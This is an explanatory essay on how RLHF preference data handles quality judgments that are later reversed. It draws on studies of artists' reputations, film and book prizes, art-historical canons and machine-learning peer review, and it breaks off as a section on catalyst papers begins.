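# How training data should treat quality judgments that later consensus reverses

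## How ratings enter training, and what it means for one to be reversed

AI developers use human ratings to teach models which outputs are good. A chatbot company, for instance, pays people to compare the chatbot's answers, then trains it to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. Some of the judgments that models learn from do not last. Prize juries have honoured films that few people now remember, reviewers have rejected papers that went on to shape their fields, and clinical trials have discredited treatments that were standard for years.

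A *contemporaneous rating* is a judgment of quality made when the work, paper or treatment is new. The *later verdict* is the judgment that prevails among the relevant people after a stated period. A *reversal* is a later verdict that contradicts the contemporaneous rating. For example, critics might pan a film in its first week, and critics forty years later might rank it among the best of its decade. A model trained only on the first reviews would still score the film low.

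Ratings reach a language model by two routes. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a large body of text, which includes old reviews, prize announcements and clinical guidelines. They then collect new judgments of the model's own answers and train on those directly. This second route, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is easier to follow from start to finish.

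### From one choice to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes the usual sequence. Developers first fine-tune a model on answers people wrote. They then ask people to compare answers the model produced, and fit a second model, the reward model, to those comparisons. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. Comparisons are useful because most people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

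Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF. A rater sees the request "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence" and two answers. Answer A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. Answer B attributes the colour to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". The rater picks A. The result is a *preference pair*, which consists of two items and a label that records which one the rater judged better.

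Many interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the mark to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards the strength of the preference. Lambert adds in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the method, that the chosen answer need not be correct. The rater only has to prefer it to the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

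To turn such choices into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a score and makes the probability of a win depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B.

This is the logistic function of d. A wins half the time if the scores are equal, 73 percent of the time if it leads by one point, and 88 percent of the time if it leads by two. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so a score has no meaning by itself. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that the formula grew out of matching players in games, and that nobody had clearly explained why it should also work for answers, most of which raters never compare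 with one another.

Developers train a *reward model* on preference pairs to score outputs. They usually start with a language model and replace the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a single number. Suppose the reward model starts by giving both sky answers the same score. The penalty for the pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the rater's choice, here −ln(0.5), or 0.69. Because the rater picked A, training reduces the penalty by raising A's score relative to B's. Once A leads by two points, the penalty has fallen to 0.13. Had the rater picked B, the penalty at those same scores would be 2.13, and training would push the scores strongly in the opposite direction.

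The reward model then scores thousands of new answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model because the reward model is only an approximation, and hard optimization tends to exploit its errors. One rater's choice about the sky, even a mistaken one, therefore affects answers to questions that the rater never saw.

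Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model, so that the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one than it was in the starting model. It still fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the same preference pairs, but an answer's score is now a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in the trained model to its probability in the starting model.

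Ratings also come from *AI evaluators*, models that judge the quality of work by people or by other models. An evaluator can be, for example, a reward model or a general-purpose language model with written instructions to compare two answers or grade a manuscript. Many teams that cannot afford human raters use AI evaluators instead. These evaluators learned from human judgments, so a judgment that a person made in 2023 can shape a label that a model produces in 2026. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that AI evaluators inherit the flaws of human annotation and add systematic errors of their own.

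### Why the date of a label drops out

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for time, so standard training treats a label as equally valid regardless of when someone gave it. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, identify this as an assumption that preferences are stationary, and note that it applies to DPO as much as to training with a separate reward model. If preferences shift, the old labels look like noise.

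Suppose that 100 people have compared the same two answers over several years. The 60 who judged early all chose A, and the 40 who judged late all chose B. Let p be the probability that the reward model assigns to A being preferred. During training, each vote for A raises A's score relative to B's in proportion to 1 − p, and each vote for B lowers it in proportion to p. These effects cancel when 60(1 − p) = 40p, which gives p = 0.6 and a score for A that is 0.41 points higher. The reward model therefore rates A slightly above B, even though no recent rater chose A, and its 60 percent describes neither the early raters nor the late ones. The result would be the same if the 40 had voted first.

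In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists drift "during and after labeling" among the reasons why human preferences do not fit the theory behind a single reward score, and calls instability a problem for collecting a label once and training on it repeatedly. It is less clear how large the problem is in practice. Comparisons work best when the answers come from the current family of models, so developers already have a separate reason to prefer fresh data, which limits how old most of their pairs can get. Drift is a greater concern for datasets that people reuse for years, and greater still for judgments of art, research and medicine, where a verdict may take decades to be reversed. Researchers have proposed corrections for unreliable labels and reward models whose scores depend on time, but both require some idea of which labels are likely to be reversed.

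### Reversal and its lookalikes

Whether a judgment has been reversed depends on whose opinion counts and how much time has passed. Physicists may think highly of a physics paper after ten years and have no regard for it after thirty. The *reversal probability*, the chance that the later verdict will contradict a given rating within a stated period, also depends on both, and is undefined without a period. Three other things produce conflicting labels, and they can't be distinguished from a reversal using the labels alone.

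One is random rating error. PRISM, a public dataset of ratings that people from many countries gave to many models, contains some repeated items, which Ghafouri and colleagues used to check how consistent raters are. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on a hundred-point scale. The researchers examined 44 cases in which one rater had scored identical content at least 15 points apart, and judged that in 25 of them the content gave the rater nothing to have a preference about. Because they chose the 44 cases for their inconsistency, this share is weak evidence about ratings in general, but the greeting example shows that two labels can differ without a change of opinion.

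Random error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of raters, but adding raters does not reduce a *shared error*, a mistake that raters of one period have in common. If everyone in a profession believes the same false thing, a thousand ratings are as wrong as one, and the result looks far more certain. Reversals matter for training mostly because of shared errors, which the usual remedy for bad labels, collecting more labels, does not correct.

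Lasting disagreement between groups is different from a reversal. Liu and colleagues describe how raters differ in expertise, attention and values, and how a reward model that ignores these differences can serve its intended users badly. Groups may also interpret the task differently. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Such splits can last for decades, and they can look like reversals. If a company hires most of its raters from one group this year and from the other next year, the majority label flips although nobody has changed their mind. The reversal is real if the relevant population itself has changed, as when the doctors who favoured an operation retire and their successors reject it, even if no single doctor ever changed sides.

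One person's change of mind is not a reversal either. A PRISM rater gave the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" a score of 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues think the rater probably saw balance on one occasion and evasion on the other, and formed each opinion on the spot. Even if the rater had settled on a new view, other raters could have moved in the opposite direction and left the prevailing judgment unchanged.

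### Five causes

Son and colleagues give several reasons why preferences shift over time, including new information, changes in who answers the questions, and social and cultural influence. Sorting reversals by cause helps in deciding what to do with an old rating.

| Cause of the reversal | Example | Standing of the first rating |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | A trial finds that a widely prescribed drug works no better than a placebo. | Perhaps reasonable at the time, but wrong about the drug |
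| Closer examination | A reader finds a gap in a proof that the referees had accepted. | Wrong, and the means to see it were there |
| Changed standards of taste | Critics admire a film for the roughness that their predecessors disliked. | Right by the old standard, wrong by the new one |
| Changed circumstances | An answer that names Jacob Zuma as president of South Africa goes out of date in February 2018. | Right when someone made it |
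| A decision by an authority without new evidence | A company rewrites its instructions to raters, and long answers that used to win now lose. | No more or less accurate than before |

Liu and colleagues take their running example, the South African case, from a pair of responses in PRISM. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and warns that political positions can change. Raters in 2017 and 2023 could disagree about this pair and both be right.

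The drug never worked, so the trial result applies to the earlier years as well, and labels from those years should be corrected. The 2017 label should not be corrected in this way, because Zuma was president then and left office later. Taste is harder, because people disagree about whether the early critics missed something in the film or merely had other tastes. A decision by an authority may be wise or foolish, but the change alone is no reason to think the new label is closer to the truth.

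Many reversals have mixed causes. Reviewers may reject a computing method as impractical, and fifteen years later cheap hardware makes it the obvious choice. People then call the reviewers short-sighted, as if closer examination of the method had reversed the judgment, although the main change was in the hardware.

### Three possible targets

Liu and colleagues write that the central difficulty with varied human feedback is deciding whether to estimate the average view, the view of a subgroup, a personal view for each user, or some robust combination. These options all concern whose judgment counts. When judgments can be reversed, we must also choose when the judgment that counts is made, and there are three candidates.

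Training can aim at what people prefer now. Son and colleagues adopt this target, with good reason. Current users can say whether the system serves them, and developers can check this with a new round of ratings. But present judgments include errors that many people now share. Son and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that stays fixed after release serves its future users according to their past preferences.

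Another possible training target is the judgment people will make later. This is attractive when later judges will know more, as they often do about drugs. Doctors' current belief about a drug is of little use to a patient if a trial is about to refute it. But the later labels don't exist at training time, so developers would have to forecast them or wait. An expected trial result is a much stronger reason to depart from present opinion than an expected change in fashion.

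The last target is the judgment that people made at a given date, with the date as part of what the model learns. Such a model could report that critics disliked a film in 1960 and admired it in 2000, without averaging the two. This target gives up no information, and it is the only sensible one for the question of who was president of South Africa in 2016. But someone who asks whether the film is good, without mentioning a year, still needs an answer, and the target doesn't determine which date to use.

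### What public preference datasets contain about time

Methods that depend on a rating's age require a record of when the rating was made, and public datasets are uneven in providing one. The early releases from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models and vote, are among the better ones. LMSYS (2023), the group that ran the site, published 33,000 conversations with votes from April to June 2023, each with a timestamp and an anonymized user ID. Researchers can use these two fields to order the votes in time and see whether a given user's votes shift.

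The site later took the name LMArena. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 votes cast from 17 April to 25 July 2025. On 27 May the site officially launched a new interface that let visitors continue a conversation after voting, with the winning answer carried over as context for two newly drawn models. About 70 percent of votes were the first in their session. When LMArena included the later votes, the scores of all Gemini models fell and the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. Someone who compared April with July without knowing about the new interface could mistake this for a change in taste.

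The same release also shows a sharp drop in the share of prompts categorized as "instruction following", largely because LMArena had switched to a stricter model for sorting prompts. The weight that voters gave to style stayed fairly stable. Changes in how LMArena collected and sorted votes therefore accounted for much of the apparent movement over a few months, which is a reason to record the method next to each date.

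Commercial rating data are mostly not public. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them; the largest recent human datasets that accompany models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer releases. Vendors typically deliver ratings in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a small contract, so the buyer should know a label's age to within days, even if the public doesn't. The instructions to raters are usually secret too. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 and later deleted them, but Lambert has put a recovered copy online. Without the instructions, an outsider cannot tell whether ratings changed because raters changed their views or because the company changed its rules.

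Measuring reversals requires not only dates but also repeated judgments of the same item, made a long time apart. Ghafouri and colleagues report that current datasets typically lack repeated items across sessions. The two Arena releases cover about three months each, and the later one compares models that did not exist when LMSYS collected the earlier one. There are records of people judging the same thing again after ten or fifty years, but they concern films, books, papers and treatments, and most are older than language models.

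## How reputations in the arts last or fade

The arts have the longest records of people judging the same thing repeatedly. Historians have ranked the painters of the Italian Renaissance for more than four centuries, and American newspapers have printed opinions of artists for more than two. Researchers studying these records seem to disagree about how long a good reputation lasts. Some find that it starts to fade when the artist dies. Others find that half of the painters a sixteenth-century writer considered most important are still considered so today.

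### Newspaper praise after an artist's death

Zhang, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *The fragility of artists’ reputations from 1795 to 2020*, measured praise in 32 billion words of text from 20 widely read American newspapers. They divided the text into five-year periods and trained a separate word-embedding model on each. These models represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words that appear in similar contexts. If journalists of the 1920s wrote about a composer in the terms they used for gifted people, the models for those years give the composer's name numbers similar to those for "gifted".

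An artist's score for a period is the average closeness of their name to favourable words, such as "gifted" and "accomplished", minus its average closeness to unfavourable ones, such as "mediocre". The scores correlated at 0.75 with a survey of opinions about artists. The researchers standardized the scores within each period, then compared each artist's scores at different dates for 3,394 painters, writers, architects, composers and musicians.

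Artists' scores held steady during their last years of life and began to fall right after death, by nearly one standard deviation in a century. If the scores follow a bell curve, a fall of that size takes an artist who outscored 84 percent of the others down to the middle. A second estimate in the same paper is lower, about 0.7 standard deviations per century for the first two centuries. The researchers could follow the average artist for only 37.5 years, and 5 percent of them for almost a century, so the long-run figure is based on a minority of the artists.

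Among artists ranked by how much journalists admired them before death, the top quarter later dropped steeply while the bottom quarter barely moved, and after a century the gap between the two groups had shrunk by more than half. Part of this is regression toward the mean. An unusually high score at one moment is probably due in part to temporary luck, such as a well-timed exhibition or an error in the measurement. But the artists journalists had admired most were still ahead, on average, of those they had admired least.

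Dying young delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Artists who died before 40 kept their standing for about 40 years, then lost it quickly, and after a century their standing was no higher than that of artists who had died old. Artists from racial minorities lost little standing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier prejudice had held their scores down. If so, later journalists were correcting a shared error while other artists' reputations faded.

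The general decline in artists' reputations coincides with falling press coverage and changing taste. Newspapers write far less about artists once they are dead, and when Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the amount of coverage, the fall in reputation shrank by about a third. This may be because people tend to like what they see often, though journalists may also write less about artists they have stopped admiring. The researchers could test the role of taste only for painters. They sorted the painters by genre and estimated how much each genre appealed to the public in each period. Adjusting for these shifts reduced the painters' decline by about 30 percent. The two reductions cannot be added together, because one covers all artists and the other only painters, and because a genre that goes out of fashion probably gets less coverage too.

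### Why famous artists give the opposite impression

Most people believe that artistic reputations hold or grow. Zhang and colleagues asked 500 people how the standing of 50 well-known artists had changed over a century. More than 63 percent thought the artists' reputations had stayed level or risen, although the artists' newspaper scores had declined.

The researchers traced the mistake to the artists people have in mind. They took the 50 dead artists whom newspapers mentioned most often between 2016 and 2020 and found that their reputations had risen slightly since their deaths. When they extended the list to the top 500, the decline was plain. Suppose 1,000 artists die equally admired, and over the next century the reputations of 100 rise and those of 900 fall. A list of the 50 best known will consist mostly or entirely of artists whose reputations rose, and anyone who judges from it will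 conclude that reputations grow with time. This survivor selection also affects the study, because Zhang and colleagues drew their artists from a database of people with Wikipedia pages, which leaves out anyone the world has completely forgotten. The true average decline is probably steeper than they measured.

Stories of neglected genius also leave out the artists who stayed ignored. The researchers looked separately at artists whom newspapers began to mention only after their deaths, and they give van Gogh, Kafka and Vermeer as examples. These artists' reputations rose for about half a century and then declined like everyone else's. This group includes only artists who became known later, so it can't be used to estimate how many never did.

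### Prizewinners and their rivals

Prizes are closer to the labels in a preference dataset, because a jury picks one work over others at a known date. In *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, Ginsburgh (2003) compared the best-picture Oscars for films of 1950 to 1980 with three lists from the late 1990s of the best films of all time. More than 1,500 people in the American film industry chose the first list, a poll of critics chose the second, and the critic Leonard Maltin chose the third. Ginsburgh counted how many lists each film appeared on.

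In 18 of the 31 years, the Academy gave the award to a film other than the one that now ranks highest. *The Greatest Show on Earth* won for 1952 but is on none of the three lists, while *Singin' in the Rain*, from the same year, is on all three and was not nominated. *Ben-Hur* won for 1959 and is also on none, while *North by Northwest* and *Some Like It Hot*, from the same year, are on all three. For 1968, the Academy did not choose *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the only film from that year on every list.

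The Academy chose the later favourite in 13 of 31 years. A random draw would have found it in about six, if it had always been among five nominees. Most winners also kept some of their reputation, with 20 of the 31 on at least one list and about a quarter on all three. Other juries did worse. Of 65 films that won a Golden Globe, 45 are on no list, although with about two winners a year some were bound to be left off. The New York Film Critics Circle chose 29 films, of which four are on all three lists.

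The Academy had 5,600 voters in 2003. Even if it had fewer in the 1950s, random error is unlikely to explain many of the misses. The misses more likely come from tastes the voters shared, or from differences between the Academy and the people who made the lists. Some of the list makers must have known which films had won, and if this influenced them, it probably made the agreement look better than it was.

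For novels, Ginsburgh compared Booker Prize winners from 1969 to 1982 with the other books on the shortlist, measuring lasting quality by the number of editions published between 11 and 20 years after the prize. Three of the 14 winners did better than their shortlisted rivals, nine did worse and two tied. Because each winner had about three to five rivals, roughly three winners would have come out ahead even if the judges had chosen from the shortlist at random. Ginsburgh concludes that winners and shortlisted titles do not differ in quality, but adds that winners might have looked better beside books that never reached the shortlist. In his remaining case, a piano competition, the order of playing affected the ranking, although it was drawn by lot.

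### Painters who kept their place

The evidence for persistence comes mostly from older art. Ginsburgh and Weyers (2005), in *Persistence and Fashion in Art*, followed 253 painters through seven art histories, from the enlarged 1568 edition of Giorgio Vasari's *Lives* of Italian artists to the Grove *Dictionary of Art* of 1996. They ranked the painters in each work by the number of lines or mentions it gives them.

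Of the 56 painters with the most space in Vasari, 28 are also in the dictionary's top 56. Two lists of 56 drawn at random from the 253 names would share about 12. Nine painters are in the top 56 of all seven works: Michelangelo, Raphael, Giotto, Titian, Leonardo, Andrea del Sarto, Perugino, Mantegna and Piero della Francesca. A coefficient of agreement among all seven rankings is 0.499, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement).

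Reputations did persist on average, but individual painters moved a good deal in the rankings. The rank correlation between Vasari and the 1996 dictionary is only 0.35, against 0.81 between the dictionary and a French history from the 1950s. Francesco Salviati ranked seventh in Vasari, but two of the three twentieth-century works omit him and the third ranks him 27th. Botticelli fell from 45th to 128th within about a century and is now 11th. Vasari favoured Florence, where painters prized drawing, over Venice, where they prized colour. He ranked the Venetian Veronese 121st, while a French historian a hundred years later ranked Veronese fourth.

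Some of the differences come from ordinary disagreement between historians. To check their choice of sources, Ginsburgh and Weyers compared each of three historians they had used with another historian from about the same time. Two of the pairs shared 44 and 45 of their top 56 painters. The third pair, Bernard Berenson and Adolfo Venturi, shared only 32, barely more than Vasari shares with a dictionary published four centuries later.

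A second study, Ginsburgh and Weyers's *On the Formation of Canons* (2010), started from the dictionary's top 50 Italian and top 50 Flemish painters and worked backwards. Half of the Italians were already in Vasari's top 50, and 26 of the Flemish painters had entered the canon by 1675. Vasari had also written biographies of 45 of the 50 Italians, so later historians mostly promoted painters he had covered and rarely discovered new ones.

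Several artists' reputations rose because of new evidence about who had painted what, and changes in taste had little to do with it. Historians had long credited Cimabue with the Rucellai Madonna, a large altarpiece in Florence. When they reassigned it to Duccio, his reputation rose without anyone having to change their opinion of the painting. Pietro Cavallini was thought to be a pupil of Giotto until the discovery of his *Last Judgment* in a Roman church in 1900 led scholars to reassess him.

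Another test compares a critic's judgments with later art prices. Roger de Piles, a French critic who championed colour, published a table in 1708 that marked painters out of 20 for composition, drawing, colour and expression. Raphael and Rubens came first with 65 points out of 80. *Taste Endures!* (Graddy, 2013) compared these marks with three centuries of art prices and found that the works of painters with higher marks had earned greater returns and more critical acclaim.

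In an earlier version of the work, *The Extraordinary Art Critic Roger de Piles (1635-1709)*, Graddy split the painters at the middle total, 44 points. Between 1920 and 2010, prices rose by 7.32 percent a year for the higher group and 3.53 percent for the lower. Over 90 years, these rates multiply prices by about 580 and 23, before inflation. In an older and smaller set of sales, from 1740 to 1960, the rates were 1.97 and 1.55 percent, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. De Piles's marks for drawing had less and less influence on prices until 1960, while his marks for colour apparently had more, so his totals continued to track prices even as buyers' reasons changed.

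Prices are an incomplete record of how reputations change. De Piles gave Michelangelo 37 points, fewer than he gave Abraham van Diepenbeeck, who is now little remembered. Historians have since rejected that score, since Michelangelo ranks first among Italians in the 1996 dictionary. But sales since 1920 include only one of his paintings, so prices can hardly show the error. Cheap pictures that lose value also tend to drop out of the auction records, so the records overstate how well paintings hold their value.

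The reputations of painters from the Low Countries have been less stable. Around 1720, Arnold Houbraken described some 600 painters and singled out 61 as the greatest of the century from 1560 to 1660. In *The test of time*, Vermeylen, van Dijck and de Laet (2013) looked for those 61 in six other reference works published between about 1700 and 2000. Rubens, Van Dyck and Rembrandt stayed at or near the top throughout. Gaspar Netscher fell from fourth in the earliest work to around 42nd. Vermeer, whom Houbraken left off his list, first appears around 1850 in the works they consulted, and ranks fourth in a 1996 dictionary.

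The same data can look stable or volatile depending on the statistic. Only 16 percent of Houbraken's 61 painters appear in all the works, and Vermeylen and colleagues call the canon "much more volatile than previously assumed". That percentage depends on the narrowest book in the set, because a single omission excludes a painter. Jan Steen, now ranked fifth, is excluded because the earliest work omits him. The nine Italians who never left the top 56 are also 16 percent of Vasari's leading group, although they had to meet a stricter standard than being mentioned. Vermeylen and colleagues fairly criticize the Italian study on the grounds that a correlation between two rankings doesn't show what happened to each painter in between.

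### How decline and persistence can both be real

Older artists can lose reputation relative to newer ones without changing rank among themselves. If all painters born before 1700 lost one standard deviation relative to newer artists, each would have declined, but their order would be the same. Zhang and colleagues standardized scores within each period, so they measured a dead artist's reputation relative to everyone the newspapers were discussing at the time, including newcomers. Ginsburgh and Weyers measured changes in rank within what they call "closed" canons, which admit nobody who came after 1600. They expect that a list of the greatest European painters of all time would include Picasso and Pollock and drop Botticelli.

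The studies also measure different things. Newspaper scores measure the tone of the writing, while the length of an entry measures attention. The French historian who ranked Veronese fourth was lukewarm about him but still gave him more space than Leonardo. Later historians also copy earlier ones. Jacob Burckhardt, who wrote one of the seven histories, said he had copied over 700 excerpts from Vasari for another of his books. Part of the agreement among historians therefore comes from copying, and Ginsburgh and Weyers say they cannot separate this from a shared recognition of merit in their data. Prices add the opinions of buyers, but only about works that come up for sale.

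The largest difference is probably how much sorting had already happened when the record begins. Juries judge films and novels within about a year of their release. Vasari wrote more than two centuries after Giotto's death, and de Piles scored painters who were born, on average, 150 years before his table appeared. By then most of the weaker reputations had faded. Graddy grants that the painters' established fame may have helped de Piles. She cites a contrasting study by William Landes, which found that of the American artists whose work hung in three major exhibitions between 1900 and 1939, fewer than half had a work at auction at the end of the century. A judgment that has already lasted a century is much less likely to be reversed than one made when a work first appears, even if the later judge is no more perceptive.

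### Praise and neglect as labels

Strong praise for a new work is more likely to weaken over time than to turn into contempt. The artists whom newspapers admired most fell the most in reputation but kept part of their lead over other artists. A dataset label that calls a new novel a masterpiece is therefore probably too high, while one that calls it better than the average novel of its year is much less likely to be wrong.

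In a preference pair, the size of the gap between the two works matters more than the prestige of the jury. The Booker results suggest that preferring the winner to a shortlisted book is little better than chance by the second decade. Preferring a shortlisted book to one that no judge considered should be much more reliable, though Ginsburgh did not test this. If old works fade together, pairs from the same period can keep their order, but pairs that match an old work with a new one may flip.

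Neglect is harder to interpret because most neglected works leave no later record, but Houbraken's book allows a rough calculation. Of the 61 painters he singled out, 16, or about a quarter, are among the 40 ranked highest in the 1996 dictionary. The other 24 are painters he did not choose. Even if all 24 were among the roughly 540 others in his book, fewer than 5 percent of those he passed over reached the top 40. The painters he singled out were thus at least five times as likely to get there. But he passed over so many painters that they still make up most of the top 40. A model that learned only to repeat his choices would usually be right about an individual painter but would miss more than half of the later canon.

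These figures cover only painters who were already in a book. Vermeer was not on Houbraken's list, and Vasari never mentioned Paolo Veneziano, a Venetian whom the dictionary now places near its top 50. A dataset that counts unreviewed works as bad would wrongly treat omissions like these as low ratings.

To estimate how often praise or neglect is reversed, a dataset builder needs a list drawn up at the time, such as every film released in 1952, and must track every title on it, including the forgotten ones. Starting from works that are famous today makes early praise look too durable and rescue from neglect look too common. The result also depends on when the builder checks. Botticelli's reputation would have counted as reversed a century after Vasari, but by 1996 it stood higher than Vasari had put it.

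## How well peer review anticipates a paper's later standing

Scientific peer review leaves a fuller record than prize juries do. Reviewers score the papers they reject as well as the ones they accept, and citation databases show what later happened to many papers in both groups. The best data come from machine learning, where researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) posts its submissions' review scores online, and NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers.

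A rejection can seem mistaken because a second committee might have accepted the paper that same month, or because researchers might come to value it years later. Only the second case is a reversal, but the first is so common in machine learning that anyone counting reversals has to allow for it.

### Two committees, one paper

In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence, the programme chairs of NeurIPS, sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. They describe the outcome in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They split on the other 43, or 26 percent, so each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have split on 37.5 percent, so the reviewers did only modestly better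 than chance.

The sample was small, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that anywhere from 38 percent to a little over 60 percent of accepted papers would be accepted again in a rerun. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers at the 2021 conference, as reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). The two committees disagreed on 23 percent of the papers, and again about half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. They agreed least about which papers were outstanding. One committee picked 29 papers for talks or other special billing and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Many of the disagreements were close calls, and the disagreement rate falls to 16 percent if decisions that a committee had marked as borderline count as agreement. On 24 papers,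 however, the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

To explain the 2014 disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence divided each score into three parts: one shared by all the paper's reviewers, one for the reviewer's general leniency, and one for the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. Once leniency was removed, the shared and personal parts contributed almost equally to the variation in scores. Adding reviewers averages out only the personal part, and each additional reviewer helps less.

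Agreement between committees would not prove that they were right. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both accept the papers with the most references, and so agree perfectly but choose badly. Some mistakes are unavoidable, and Cortes and Lawrence suggest that scattered ones may be preferable because they don't shut out the same kind of paper every time.

In 2021, each committee accepted about 15 percent of the papers that the other had rejected. If a dataset builder records a reversal whenever one conference rejects a paper and the next accepts it, many of those reversals will reflect only a new set of reviewers or a revised manuscript.

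### Scores and citations seven years later

To check whether the 2014 reviewers had picked the right papers, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited each one by 2021. Citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's later standing, since people also cite papers they dispute, but they are available for nearly every paper that stays in circulation. Cortes and Lawrence used the logarithm of the count so that a few very highly cited papers would not dominate the results.

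Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Cortes and Lawrence found 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers online, many of them published at other respected conferences. For those 680, the correlation was 0.22, weak but clearly above zero. They conclude that the reviewers identified poor papers well but good ones badly. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

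Reviewers had also marked whether each paper might have a major impact. Among accepted papers, this mark correlated weakly with citations (0.16), though more strongly than the main score did. The best predictor was reviewers' stated confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect this is because clear writing makes reviewers surer of their judgment and also makes a paper easier to cite.

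### Restricted range

*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (Srinivasan and Morgenstern, 2021) attributes the near-zero figure for accepted papers to restricted range, which means that scores look less predictive once only the high scorers remain. If a conference accepts only papers that score 5 or more, for example, the comparison leaves out every paper with a lower score. The near-zero figure therefore does not show that the scores were worthless.

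| Review score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later citations | 20 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 80 | 50 | 70 |

Across all eight papers the correlation is 0.76, and every accepted paper ends up with more citations than any rejected one. Among the four accepted papers alone the correlation is exactly zero, so someone who saw only those four would conclude that the reviewers had been guessing.

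Real conferences show a milder version of this. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Statistics* (2026), a tally of conference data, the standard deviation of scores at ICLR 2025 was 1.25 points for all submissions and 0.68 for accepted papers. If scores and citations were linearly related, with a correlation of 0.40 across all submissions, narrowing the spread that much would reduce the correlation to about 0.23. The NeurIPS figure was 0.05. Allowing for sampling error, the true value among accepted papers could be as high as 0.15, which would correspond to roughly 0.27 across all submissions if NeurIPS scores were similarly spread. Reviewers may therefore have had some foresight that the restricted range hides, but not a great deal.

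It also doesn't help anyone choose between two accepted papers. The low correlation is the relevant one for that choice, so a preference pair made from two accepted papers with slightly different scores gives almost no information about which will matter more.

### Why some correlations are higher

Much of the difference between studies comes from their samples. The highest correlation, 0.57, is the human baseline in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026), which sampled ICLR 2025 papers almost evenly across most of the score range and could use 126 that had citations. Huang and Zhou contrast this figure with those in *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020), which found correlations for ICLR 2020 of 0.17 among accepted posters and 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn papers. Sampling evenly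 does the opposite of restricting the range, because it fills the sample with very good and very bad papers, which are rare in an ordinary pool and easier to tell apart.

Pooling accepted and rejected papers raises the correlation for a second reason. Acceptance brings a paper more readers, some of whom will cite it, so part of the reviewers' apparent foresight is an effect of the acceptance decision.

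Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, avoided some of these problems by comparing papers that the same author submitted to a third conference, the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. Among accepted papers, an author's highest-scored submission received an average of 25.6 citations over 16 months, and the lowest-scored received 17.6. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Among rejected papers, the averages were nearly the same, at 10.0 and 9.2.

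Authors predicted their papers' later standing better than reviewers did. Su and colleagues asked authors to rank their own papers just after the submission deadline. The papers ranked first later received about twice as many citations as those ranked last, whether or not the conference accepted them. The most cited paper in the data, with 979 citations, got a final review score of 5 out of 10, lower than its authors' other submissions, though they had ranked it first. Some of what determined a paper's later standing was therefore knowable at the time, although authors may also have worked harder to promote their favourites.

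Early citations also help predict a paper's later standing. *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues, 2024) treats peer review as a forecast of citations. Among computational linguistics papers from 2016, citations in 2017 had a correlation of 0.85 with citations in 2019, while appearance at the field's main conference had a correlation of only 0.07. The comparison favors early citations, because they measure the same thing as later citations and arrive after reviewers have had to decide.

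### Papers that redirect later work

Citations show how much researchers used a paper, but not how far it changed what they worked on. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) tried to measure that change for the 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025.

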